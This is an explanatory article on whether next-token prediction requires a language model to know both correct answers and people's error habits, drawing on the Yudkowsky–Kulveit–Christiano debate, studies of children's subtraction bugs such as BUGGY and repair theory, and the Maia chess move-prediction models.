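# What predicting human mistakes demands of a language model

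## The argument that predicting a mistake is harder than making it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, most of them written by people, who misremember dates, drop minus signs, recommend losing chess moves and publish flawed proofs. Training a model to predict these documents therefore includes training it to predict mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much ability that takes. On one view, predicting a particular mistake requires knowing both the correct answer and how the writer tends to get it wrong, which is more than the writer knows. Critics reply that copying the faulty reasoning is often enough, and that some mistakes are impossible to predict.

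### Next-token prediction and log loss

The training task is called next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model receives the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token the author wrote, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have received a higher probability, and moves on to the next token. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) formally defines the probability of a whole text as the product of these probabilities, and training as the search for internal numbers that maximize the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over every text in the collection.

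The negative of that sum is a penalty called the log loss. For a single token it equals −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token the author wrote. The penalty is zero when p is 1, one bit when p is one half, and two bits when p is one quarter, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) traces the method to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and classes it as a special case of behaviour cloning, in which a machine learns to act by copying a demonstrator.

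The formula does not refer to truth. Suppose a pupil has written "7 × 8 = 54". A predictor that gave 99% to the correct answer, 56, and 1% to 54 has a loss of 6.6 bits, while one that gave 80% to 56 and 20% to 54 has a loss of 2.3 bits. In a class of a hundred pupils where eighty write 56 and twenty write 54, the first predictor averages 1.34 bits per pupil and the second averages 0.72, the lowest average possible with a single pair of probabilities for the whole class. Going lower requires information about individual pupils. A predictor that could identify from the earlier pages of each exercise book who was going to write 54 would bring the loss close to zero.

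This pull towards the true frequencies produces calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that log loss leads to a minimal form of calibration. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the texts to which it assigns more than some threshold probability, then multiplying those texts' probabilities by some common factor, and rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the loss. Training could therefore still improve the model. OpenAI's GPT-4 fits this pattern. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after next-token prediction, and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

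A base model is a model trained only on next-token prediction. The assistants people talk to have had further training that rewards helpful or correct answers, so the argument about predicting mistakes applies most directly to base models.

A language model's wrong answer need not be a prediction of a human's mistake. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models should produce falsehoods even if their training text contains none. If facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, and a fifth of them appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. They list copying human errors from the training text as a separate cause. A base model that completes "7 × 8 =" with 54 may have learned an error common among pupils, or it may just be bad at multiplication.

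### Yudkowsky's argument

The usual reference for the argument is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, posted on 8 April 2023. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.) Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting, word by word, all the text on the Internet. He then asks whether the difficulty of that job stops at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of the text.

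Yudkowsky thinks predicting text can be harder than writing it, and his first reason applies even to text without mistakes. Somewhere online there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply the primes, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder. Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist can write a results section by reporting what happened in an experiment, but the predictor has to anticipate what happened. A more recent restatement for lay readers, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which doctors write case notes on a disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later spikes a fever. The doctors can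 record this without a theory of the disease, but predicting "fever" accurately for patient after patient eventually requires one.

In these examples, the writer has the primes or the patient in the room, which the predictor lacks. A mistake is different because its cause is in the writer's head, and Yudkowsky makes a separate argument about it.

The argument starts from the difference between an error that a human might make and the error that a particular human made. Someone forging a school exercise book needs only the first, because a teacher will believe either 7 × 8 = 54 or 7 × 8 = 63. Log loss scores a model on the probability it gave to what the pupil actually wrote, so if the pupil wrote 54, any probability given to 63 is lost. This is what Yudkowsky means by saying that GPTs are trained to predict human error and not to imitate it. His essay compares this training with generative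 adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real ones, so any realistic sample will pass. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, doubted that comparison in a comment, since completing a given text in a way that looks human is, if anything, harder than predicting it. The difference between a plausible error and the actual one does not depend on the comparison with adversarial networks.

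You make errors without knowing you are about to make them. An outsider who can predict which errors you will make must know you in considerable detail, and to that extent knows something you do not.

In the last step of the argument, that outsider starts to produce text. Yudkowsky imagines the predictor as an actress hired to play you, who works out which errors you would make and performs them. If the audience judged her arithmetic by the performance, they would be judging yours. Similarly, when a base model writes a pupil's wrong answers in a pupil's voice, those answers don't show the limit of its own ability.

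Yudkowsky does not spell out what the outsider has to know. A stronger claim does, and it is easier to test: the predictor needs both the correct answer and the writer's error habits, meaning the regular ways in which that writer goes wrong. A simple formula shows why someone might believe it. Let e be the chance that the writer errs on a problem of this sort, and let q say how the errors divide among the possible wrong answers. The best forecast is then

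P(correct answer) = 1 − e, and P(a given wrong answer) = e × q(that answer).

The predictor needs to know the correct answer to use the first half of the formula, and it needs to know e and q, which are facts about the writer, to use the second. For 7 × 8, a table of pupils' past answers would supply all of this without any multiplication. For a sum that nobody has set before, there is no such table, and if the writer is usually right, the predictor must work out the correct answer because most of the probability belongs on it. The claim is weakest as e approaches 1, because the correct answer then contributes almost nothing to the forecast.

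### Slips, systematic errors and random errors

How well a mistake can be predicted depends on its kind. A slip is a chance lapse by someone who knows the right method, such as a pupil who adds 47 and 38, forgets to carry the one and writes 75 instead of 85. Nobody can predict when the lapse will happen, but its form is regular. If this pupil forgets to carry in 5% of such sums, the ideal predictor gives 85 a probability of 95% and 75 a probability of 5%, and its average loss is 0.29 bits.

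A systematic error comes from a stable faulty rule or belief and recurs in similar problems. A pupil who never carries will give 61 for 36 + 35 and make the same mistake in other sums that require carrying. Once a predictor has identified the rule, its loss on these errors can fall almost to zero. Such rules are precise enough for a computer to run, and researchers have done this with faulty rules from school subtraction.

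A random error follows no pattern in when it occurs or what form it takes. Suppose the 5% of wrong answers are spread evenly over sixteen different numbers. The lowest possible average loss then rises from 0.29 to 0.49 bits, and knowing more about the writer cannot reduce it.

The stronger claim fits slips best. In a slip, the person follows the correct procedure but misses a step, so a predictor that lacks the procedure will have trouble working out either the right answer or the wrong one. The claim is harder to defend for systematic errors.

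### Kulveit's reply

A day later, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, posted the longest criticism on the page. Kulveit accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion that predicting text does not limit a model to human level but rejected much of the reasoning. Kulveit separated systematic errors from random ones, arguing that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that led to it, while predicting random errors would be like predicting lottery numbers.

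The point about emulation seriously weakens the stronger claim. To predict the pupil who never carries, a model can add the columns without carrying and get 75, without ever computing the correct answer, 85. It does have to find out that this pupil never carries, but it can do so by trying candidate rules against the pupil's earlier answers, without marking any of them right or wrong. Yudkowsky also locates the difficulty in identifying the process behind the output. He imagines a person making up nonsense words and a mind that gives 20% to the exact word that comes next, and he argues that working out who is talking, in that much detail, is harder than saying the word. The two arguments therefore agree more than the tone of the exchange suggests, because in both a faulty process is easy to run and harder to identify. Identifying it may take considerable work, but that is a different demand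 from knowing the correct answer.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 generated mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, and in another they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the combined probability of that solution and every wrong one the generator could have written. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. A model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave it 59% against random errors and 49% against the consistent false rule. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on larger sets of problems, the share was 54 to 57% against random errors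 and about 50% against the false rule. In one exception, the correct solution got 56% against a consistent rule of a different design, which spoiled only the first multiplication in a problem.

In most of these conditions, log loss gave a true rule no advantage over a false one that was equally common and equally regular. That fits Kulveit's account, in which a predictor can learn the faulty process directly. But the training texts didn't indicate who was writing, so the models couldn't tell which rule applied, and the experiment doesn't address the problem of identification. The models were also tiny, the mathematics was synthetic, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

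Kulveit also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the GPT training task is harder than being a human, which Yudkowsky had called "naked mathematical truth." Kulveit answered that human brains also work to predict what their senses will deliver, and that this task has no upper limit on difficulty either. A physicist at a particle collider, for example, is predicting the output of enormously complicated detectors. Humans and GPTs differ instead in the data they predict, their architecture and their resources. A system with limited resources uses them where they reduce its prediction error most, and detailed forecasts of one person's errors would often reduce it less than other uses. What the loss function would reward in principle therefore tells us little about what a given model learns, just as people's wish to predict winning lottery numbers tells us nothing about their ability to do so.

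How much a model gains by learning to predict errors depends on how much of the loss they account for. Another commenter, Ward A, pointed out that the loss counts every token equally, while people care about only a tiny minority of them. In a sentence that mentions "Nairobi, the capital of Kenya", a reader cares whether the model knows the country, but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much in training. A wrong digit in a pupil's sum is also only one token among many. Training does push a model to predict that digit, but the push may be weak compared with the pressure to improve its other predictions.

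Yudkowsky answered that the essay was meant only to rebut people who say that training on human text is imitation, and that imitation cannot yield abilities the imitated people lack. He agreed that the claim Kulveit attacked would be false as a comparison of the two tasks in the abstract, but denied having made it. The argument continued in later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One reviewer complained that the essay proves the easy point that the training task is prediction, then draws a much more doubtful conclusion about what the trained model is. Another commenter took the disputed sentence to mean only that the task leaves room for improvement above human level, as practically every task does, including chess and computing the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that reading.

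On that reading Yudkowsky is right, and Kulveit never denied it. But even if training would reward a model for anticipating your errors, that does not show that any model does so, or that a model that does works out the correct answer first. The same reviewer also called the question of a model trained only on human text "academic in 2024", because by then developers added synthetic data and human feedback. The question is still practical for base models and for any system trained specifically to predict what people do.

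### Christiano's question

Christiano had raised a deeper question on the day the essay appeared, in a comment on the copy posted to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, but asked whether the model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say.

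Christiano gave the example of asking a model how a news story will turn out. One can ask directly, or ask the model to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the answer is better with the human reasoning, then some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when people take them. Christiano expected that in the limit a model would be intelligent in order to predict, and would have almost no use for copying human reasoning. He also expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so how much models rely on such copying before then is an empirical question.

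He used an analogy to explain why the difficulty of perfect prediction tells us little about how able a predictor is. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can win a third of the time just by guessing. Human error may be similar, with a few common patterns that anyone can learn and a remainder that hardly any predictor gets right.

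Christiano's distinction applies directly to mistakes. A model that gives a high probability to 75 may have worked out 85 and then allowed for a forgotten carry, or it may have followed the pupil's own steps to 75 without representing 85. The output is the same in both cases, and the name of the training task doesn't show which one occurred. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, draws a parallel with a neuroscience theory that the brain also organises itself by constantly predicting its next sensation, and develops a model of the world as a result.

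Another commenter, titotal, asked for concrete examples and proposed chess. Titotal granted that a future GPT trained only on games between humans would need a brilliant understanding of the game to predict Magnus Carlsen at his best, but argued that it would still play human chess and lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. Chess suits this dispute because strong programs can closely approximate the correct move, and game records show the move a human made. Researchers have already built a model of this kind, Maia, which predicts the moves that chess players make. School arithmetic allows the same comparison, between an answer key and pupils' worksheets.

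When both the correct answer and the person's answer are on record, researchers can test three things about a predictor. The first is whether knowing the correct answer improves its predictions, which they can test by giving the answer key to one predictor, withholding it from another, and comparing how well they predict what people wrote. The second is whether knowing the writer's error habits helps, which they can test by comparing a predictor given the person's earlier work, or at least a measure of the person's skill, with one given only the problem. The third is whether the predictor computes the correct answer. Accurate predictions can't show this, because a model that computes 85 and then drops the carry to get 75 gives the same output as a model that never carries. Researchers have to ask the model for the correct answer separately or look for it in the network's internal activity.

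## Subtraction sums with known faulty rules

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed a game in which a computer answers typed questions and tries to pass as human. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and then answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

A single dropped carry produces this answer. In the units column, 7 + 4 makes 11, so you write 1 and carry 1. In the tens column, 5 + 6 + 1 makes 12, so you write 2 and carry 1 again. The hundreds column should be 9 + 7 + 1 = 17, but if you forget the carry, you get 16 and write 6 instead of 7. The columns further left come out right because 16 and 17 both carry 1.

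Turing does not comment on the error. Later in the paper he considers the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by giving it arithmetic problems, because it would be too accurate. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes calculated to confuse the interrogator. He also separates errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which its output is false. A machine that types 105621 by design has made an error of conclusion while functioning correctly, much like the actress in Yudkowsky's argument.

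A believable mistake is enough in Turing's game. In another of his examples, a digital computer poses as a differential analyser, an older calculating machine whose results are slightly inexact. When asked for π, the computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser would print, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator will then find it very hard to tell the two apart. Log loss would instead score those probabilities against the value the analyser did print, and it would average 1.80 bits even if they matched the analyser's true frequencies.

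If 105621 is a slip, predicting it takes a good deal of correct arithmetic. The other two ways to lose one carry in this sum give 105711, if the carry from the units is lost, and 104721, if the carry from the hundreds is lost. To list all three slips, a predictor has to add all the other columns correctly. A pupil who never carries at all would write 104611. Suppose a careful adder is right 95% of the time and divides the other 5% equally among the three slips. A predictor that has the correct answer and the list averages 0.37 bits. One that has the correct answer but no information about how people lose carries, and spreads the 5% over all the other six-digit numbers, averages 1.28 bits.

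### BUGGY

The best-documented systematic errors come from school arithmetic. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, then at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, published a well-known study of them in 1978. Brown, Burton and colleagues had set out the method in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977). They split subtraction into small procedures, such as moving from column to column, deciding whether to borrow, and looking up the difference between two digits. They linked each procedure to the ones it uses, and stored faulty versions of each, two or three on average, alongside the correct one.

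A faulty version of this kind is called a bug, as in computer programming. Once the researchers switch in a bug, the program gives a definite answer to any sum, including sums the pupil has never seen. To diagnose a pupil, the program runs single bugs and combinations of bugs on the sums in the exercise book and keeps those that reproduce the pupil's answers. Trying them all for addition and subtraction took about two seconds of processor time.

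For much of a school year, one boy's teacher thought his arithmetic was random, and at first the researchers did too. Then they noticed how many ones there were in his answers. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other digit. In a word problem about a car journey, he had to add 2975 and 1828. He worked out 5 + 8 = 13 and wrote 1, 7 + 2 = 9 and wrote 9, 9 + 8 = 17 and wrote 1, and 2 + 1 = 3 and wrote 3, so he answered 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

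Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are remarkably good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. They also noted that diagnosing the fault in a pupil's method is much harder than doing the sum. This difficulty motivated BUGGY, a computer game for training teachers. The computer plays a pupil with a bug, and the teachers set it sums until they think they have found the fault. They must then answer five new sums exactly as this pupil would, which is close to what researchers now ask of language models that simulate pupils.

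In one recorded session, the opening example was 17 + 5 = 13. The teachers guessed that when a column reached ten or more, the pupil added the two digits of its total together, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. That rule gives 51 for 21 + 39, but the simulated pupil answered 15. It later answered 21 for 51 + 1707. All three answers fit a pupil who adds up every digit: 1 + 7 + 5 is 13, 2 + 1 + 3 + 9 is 15, and 5 + 1 + 1 + 7 + 0 + 7 is 21. This rule is easier to carry out than real addition because it ignores columns. The teachers had difficulty finding it because their first sums were too similar to the opening example to distinguish it from their guess.

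Some rules are far harder to work out from their answers. Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Children's bugs are easier to find because most differ only slightly from the correct procedure and many children share them. In *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, Young and O'Shea (1981) examined over 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds and accounted for most of the faulty strategies by simple changes to a set of rules for correct subtraction, such as leaving out a rule or adding one from another kind of sum.

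### Three answers to 62 − 38

For the sum 62 − 38, the correct method starts in the units column, where 2 is smaller than 8. You borrow ten, which turns the 2 into 12 and the 6 into 5. Then 12 − 8 = 4 and 5 − 3 = 2, so the answer is 24.

To solve 62 − 38, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, works out 8 − 2 = 6 and 6 − 3 = 3, and writes 36. A pupil who borrows without reducing the next column works out 12 − 8 = 4 and 6 − 3 = 3, and writes 34. The researchers list these bugs in their catalogue as Smaller-From-Larger and Borrow-No-Decrement.

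Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, tried to explain why children have these bugs and not others. They wrote out correct subtraction as twelve rules and asked what happens when one is missing. Without the rule for borrowing when the top digit is too small, the pupil tries to take 8 from 2 and gets stuck. Brown and VanLehn propose that the pupil then improvises, which they call a repair. One repair is to swap the two digits, which gives 36. Another is to write 0 in that column, on the reasoning that nothing is left when you take eight apples from two, which gives 30. Some pupils abandon the sum. Borrow-No-Decrement needs no repair, because a pupil who lacks only the rule for reducing the next column never gets stuck.

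The twelve rules let us count how much of the correct method a predictor needs. Six of them describe how to borrow, and a pupil who has lost the instruction to borrow never uses them, so five rules and a swap are enough to get 36. Seven rules are enough to get 34. The faulty procedure is simpler than the correct one in the sense that it needs fewer rules, and a program can run it without computing the correct answer, 24.

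BUGGY contains the whole correct procedure, since Brown and Burton defined every bug as a change to it. A defender of the stronger claim could point to this, and the correct procedure did help the researchers work out which bugs to include in their catalogue. But the program doesn't always need all of it to predict an answer. With Smaller-From-Larger switched in, BUGGY predicts 36 for 62 − 38, and it would do so even if someone had deleted the borrowing rules from memory.

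The correct procedure is also a poor guide to which mistakes children make. Brown and VanLehn found that some deletions lead to methods so odd that experienced diagnosticians expect never to see them. For example, a pupil would fail to reduce an ordinary digit when borrowing but would still handle a borrow across a zero. To rule out such methods, they had to add restrictions based on how children learn, for instance that nobody loses the ordinary case of a rule while keeping the special case. Within those limits, few errors are possible. Brown and colleagues list a little over twenty wrong answers to 15300 − 9522 that their bugs produce, including 14222 from Smaller-From-Larger.

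Some faulty rules are no shorter than the correct one. One pupil in the 1977 report carried properly but never cleared the carry, and so added it again in every later column. For 328 + 917, this pupil found 8 + 7 = 15, wrote 5 and carried 1. The next column was 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is right. In the last column the pupil added the old carry again, so 3 + 9 became 13 and the answer was 1345 instead of 1245. Brown and colleagues suggest that a child who counts carries on the fingers might forget to bend them back. To predict this pupil's answers, you need nearly all the rules of ordinary addition, plus the fault.

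Many bugs produce wrong answers only in certain sums. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes pupils who, when they have to borrow across a zero, skip the zero and leave it unchanged. Such a pupil gets 98 for 305 − 117, instead of 188, but correctly gets 198 for 315 − 117. The same is true of Smaller-From-Larger. A pupil with this bug follows the same steps for 68 − 32 and 62 − 38 and answers 36 to both, which is right for the first sum and wrong for the second. If the two units digits are random, 55% of pairs need no borrowing. A predictor that has only the faulty rule will therefore predict many of the pupil's correct answers without working out whether they are correct.

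### How long a child keeps a bug

Burton later wrote a program called Debuggy to analyse pupils' tests automatically. VanLehn reports that researchers ran it on the work of thousands of pupils learning subtraction and observed 76 different bugs. Brown and VanLehn would say that a pupil had a bug only if it reproduced the pupil's answers on a whole test, digit for digit apart from slips.

According to *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, programs of this type, including Brown and Burton's and Young and O'Shea's, could not diagnose about half of the children whose work they analysed. The programs used only the pupils' final answers, not their working, so some failures may reflect missing information more than a lack of pattern in the errors.

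The share of pupils with stable bugs also falls quickly with age. In one study reported in VanLehn's *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (1987), 49% of third graders (about eight or nine years old) had stable subtraction bugs and 19% had no bugs. The figures were 27% and 39% in fourth grade, and 13% and 60% in fifth grade. Between 27% and 34% of each grade were in neither group.

Children with stable bugs often had the same bug when researchers retested them two days later, and some still had it after six months. Other children changed bugs in the middle of a test, which VanLehn calls bug migration. He traces one case to textbooks that introduced borrowing with two-column sums, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. A child who has learned both descriptions gets stuck on 365 − 109, because no column fits both. The child may borrow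 from the tens and get the correct answer, 256, borrow from the hundreds and get 166, or not reduce any column and get 266.

VanLehn prints a test on which one child did all three. On the first three sums the child reduced no column, on the next two borrowed correctly, and on the last seven always borrowed from the left. No single bug explains these answers, but they are far from random. Someone who knew the three options and expected the child to repeat the last choice would have been right on nine of the eleven sums after the first. VanLehn attributes this pattern to a constant gap in the child's knowledge, which the child repairs in different ways. One of the repairs happens to give the correct answer, so a good forecast for this child has to include it.

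### The value of the correct answer, in bits

Log loss can measure how much each kind of knowledge contributes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of a class answer 62 − 38 with 24, 25% with 36, 10% with 34, and 5% with something else. Assume there are 100 possible answers, from 0 to 99. Each predictor below gives every answer it can work out a probability equal to the share of pupils who write it, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over all the other numbers. The expected loss is the average over the class.

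| What the predictor can work out | Working | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the correct answer nor the bugs | log₂ 100 | 6.64 bits |
| Only the bugs (36 and 34) | 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) + 0.10 × log₂(1/0.10) + 0.65 × log₂(98/0.65) = 0.500 + 0.332 + 4.704 | 5.54 bits |
| Only the correct answer (24) | 0.60 × log₂(1/0.60) + 0.40 × log₂(99/0.40) = 0.442 + 3.181 | 3.62 bits |
| Both | 0.442 + 0.500 + 0.332 + 0.05 × log₂(97/0.05) = 1.274 + 0.546 | 1.82 bits |

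In this class, working out the correct answer alone lowers the loss by 3.02 bits, while working out the bugs alone lowers it by 1.11. Doing both lowers it by 4.82 bits, more than the sum of 4.13. This is because a predictor that puts 60% on the correct answer, 24, has only about 0.4% left for each other number, so its loss is high when a quarter of the class writes 36. Working out the bugs therefore helps it more than it would help a predictor that gives every number 1%.

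Suppose one pupil in the class uses the smaller-from-larger rule 90% of the time on sums like this and is otherwise right. That pupil writes 36 with probability 0.90 and 24 with probability 0.10.

| What the predictor can work out | Working | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | log₂ 100 | 6.64 bits |
| Only the correct answer (24) | 0.10 × log₂(1/0.10) + 0.90 × log₂(99/0.90) = 0.332 + 6.103 | 6.44 bits |
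| Only the bug (36) | 0.90 × log₂(1/0.90) + 0.10 × log₂(99/0.10) = 0.137 + 0.995 | 1.13 bits |
| Both | 0.137 + 0.332 | 0.47 bits |

The order is reversed for these subtraction errors, which are the kind Kulveit had in mind. The correct answer alone saves only 0.21 bits, while the bug alone saves 5.51.

Knowing the correct answer still helps predict this pupil, who writes it one time in ten. A predictor that already knows the faulty rule saves 0.66 bits (0.10 × log₂ 99) by learning the correct answer. It would save 3.31 bits if the pupil used the faulty rule half the time, and nothing if the pupil always followed it.

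These numbers hold only if an ignorant predictor has no information about the size of the answer, but the tens digits suggest something in the twenties or thirties. If every answer fell between 20 and 39 and the predictor had that information, its loss would start at 4.32 bits instead of 6.64, and both kinds of knowledge would reduce it by less. The example also gives the single-pupil predictor the bug, which in practice it would have to identify from earlier work. For these two rules, one earlier sum may be enough. On 53 − 27, the correct answer is 26, Smaller-From-Larger gives 34 and Borrow-No-Decrement gives 36. One sum is not enough for a child who changes bugs halfway through a test.

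The stronger claim is therefore false for a pupil with a stable bug. It is much more plausible for a careful adder who loses a carry, or for a class in which some pupils are right and others have different bugs. VanLehn's figures suggest that stable bugs become less common as children get older. Half the pupils had one in third grade, but only about one in eight did by fifth grade, when 60% had no bugs and a predictor that could not subtract would have been unable to predict their answers.

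## Maia, a model of the moves chess players make

Chess offers a far larger record of human mistakes than the subtraction studies, which drew on the work of thousands of pupils. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used this record to test how closely a program can predict what people do. Programs have played better than any human since about 2005, so a computer can supply a nearly correct move in any position. Websites store every move and the time the player took over it, and people played more than a billion games online in 2019. Ratings measure the skill of each player, from beginners to the world champion.

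An Elo rating rises when a player wins and falls when they lose, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. Most of this research uses games from Lichess, a free website. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, the average rating there was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Some Lichess players are 2,600 points apart, which *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes as thirteen successive 200-point steps.

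The moves are only nearly correct, because nobody has solved chess. Chess programs, known as engines, estimate how good a position is. Stockfish, one of the strongest, gives its estimates in hundredths of a pawn. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg turned each estimate into a chance of winning by looking up how often Lichess players won from positions with that estimate. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A move that differs from the engine's top-rated move is often not a mistake, since many positions offer two or more good moves.

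### How Maia makes a prediction

Maia adapts the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero has a neural network that assigns a probability to each move in a given position and estimates who will win. It combines this network with a search that looks ahead at the consequences of promising moves. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero.

Maia has the same kind of network but no search, and it learns from human games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took Lichess games from January 2016 to November 2019, leaving out the fastest kinds of game and any moves made after a player had less than 30 seconds left. They sorted the games into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to 1900, with both players in the same group, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each group. Each network receives the current position and each player's last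 six moves, and gives a probability to every legal move. The training is next-token prediction with moves in place of tokens and the same log loss.

To get a prediction, you give the network a position and take the move with the highest probability. The network does not look ahead, and in the researchers' tests adding a search made the predictions worse. The training games include no engine estimates, so they don't mark any move as a mistake. The only hint of a move's quality is the result of the game, which the network also learns to predict.

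Maia plays like an amateur because its training rewards it for matching amateurs' moves. About 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength, so a shortage of games doesn't explain Maia's amateur play.

### Maia against Stockfish and Leela

For the test, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg drew 10,000 new games for each of the nine ratings. They dropped each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and any moves made with little time left. This left about 500,000 positions per rating. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's top choice is the move the human played.

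Fifteen versions of Stockfish, which looked ahead between 1 and 15 single moves, matched 33 to 41% of human moves. The best of eight versions of Leela matched 46%. The Maia networks matched 46 to 53%, with the lowest score coming when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Each network was most accurate for players rated at or slightly above the level it was trained on.

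Maia predicted amateurs' moves better than these superhuman engines did, though it plays at amateur strength. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) let people play against it on Lichess, using the network closest to each opponent's rating. It performed at a rating of about 1250 against 1100-rated opponents and about 2140 against 2500-rated opponents.

An engine always predicts the move it considers best, so its accuracy here is the share of positions in which the human played that move. The deepest-searching Stockfish predicted the human's move about two times in five. It is close to a predictor that knows only the correct answers, like the one in the subtraction example that could work out only 24.

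The Stockfish results also support the answer key in one respect. Every version of Stockfish, even those with a short search, predicted strong players better than weak ones. For almost every rating, the versions that searched deepest predicted best. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that the best Stockfish version for predicting a weak player is the strongest one available, even though it plays far better than that person. A likely reason is that weak players also try to find good moves and often succeed, while an engine with a short search makes mistakes that people don't.

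The highest score fell from 39.1% at depth 1 to 35.4% at depth 5, then rose to 39.8% at depth 9, 40.6% at depth 11 and 41.1% at depth 15. Looking one move ahead thus predicted people's moves better than looking five ahead, and the strongest versions scored almost the same despite clear differences in playing strength.

Tang and colleagues later compared the same families of programs on 106,740 positions, with the players divided into three groups. They found that the value of engine strength depends on who is playing.

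| Predictor | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.22% | 38.25% | 40.71% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.86% | 39.83% | 44.61% |
| Leela, weakest of three versions | 40.46% | 44.45% | 48.69% |
| Leela, strongest of three versions | 39.97% | 44.29% | 47.75% |
| Maia 1100 | 51.48% | 49.13% | 45.85% |
| Maia 1900 | 48.51% | 52.26% | 53.20% |

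Searching to depth 15 instead of depth 3 improved Stockfish's predictions by only 0.6 percentage points for players rated up to 1600, but by 3.9 for players above 2000. The strongest Leela did slightly worse than the weakest in every group. Making these engines stronger therefore did little or nothing to help them predict average players, though it did help Stockfish predict strong ones.

The two Maia rows show that knowing the player's level improves prediction. Using the network for the wrong level lowered the score by 3.0 points for the weakest group and 7.4 points for the strongest. For players above 2000, Maia 1100 scored below both versions of Leela, so a model of good chess predicted strong players better than a model of weak players did. Stronger players err less often, so a model predicting their moves should put more probability on good ones, and the habits of weaker players become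 misleading.

Even so, players of different levels have a lot in common. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the networks for players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions. Some moves, such as recapturing a piece, are obvious to everyone, and all the models did better when one move was much stronger than the next best. Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in these positions as in those with several good moves, so the lead did not come only from easy positions.

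Indirect evidence suggests that chess strength is of limited use in anticipating weaker players. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired Maia with a Leela network of similar strength against Stockfish, and a manager chose between their moves when they disagreed. Maia alone scored 40% of the available points and Leela alone 35%. With a second copy of Stockfish as manager, the team scored 48% when the manager looked one move ahead and at most 50% when it looked further, although a manager searching to depth 15 would have scored 94% playing by itself. With a manager network that had learned only from the results of the team's games, without access to the proposed moves, the team scored 54%.

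Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the expert chose moves that only an expert could follow up, without allowing for the mistakes its team would make later. But when they gave the team a moderately stronger version of Leela, the expert manager did better than the trained network. With even stronger versions, neither manager improved on Leela playing alone.

### Predicting which mistake and whether there will be one

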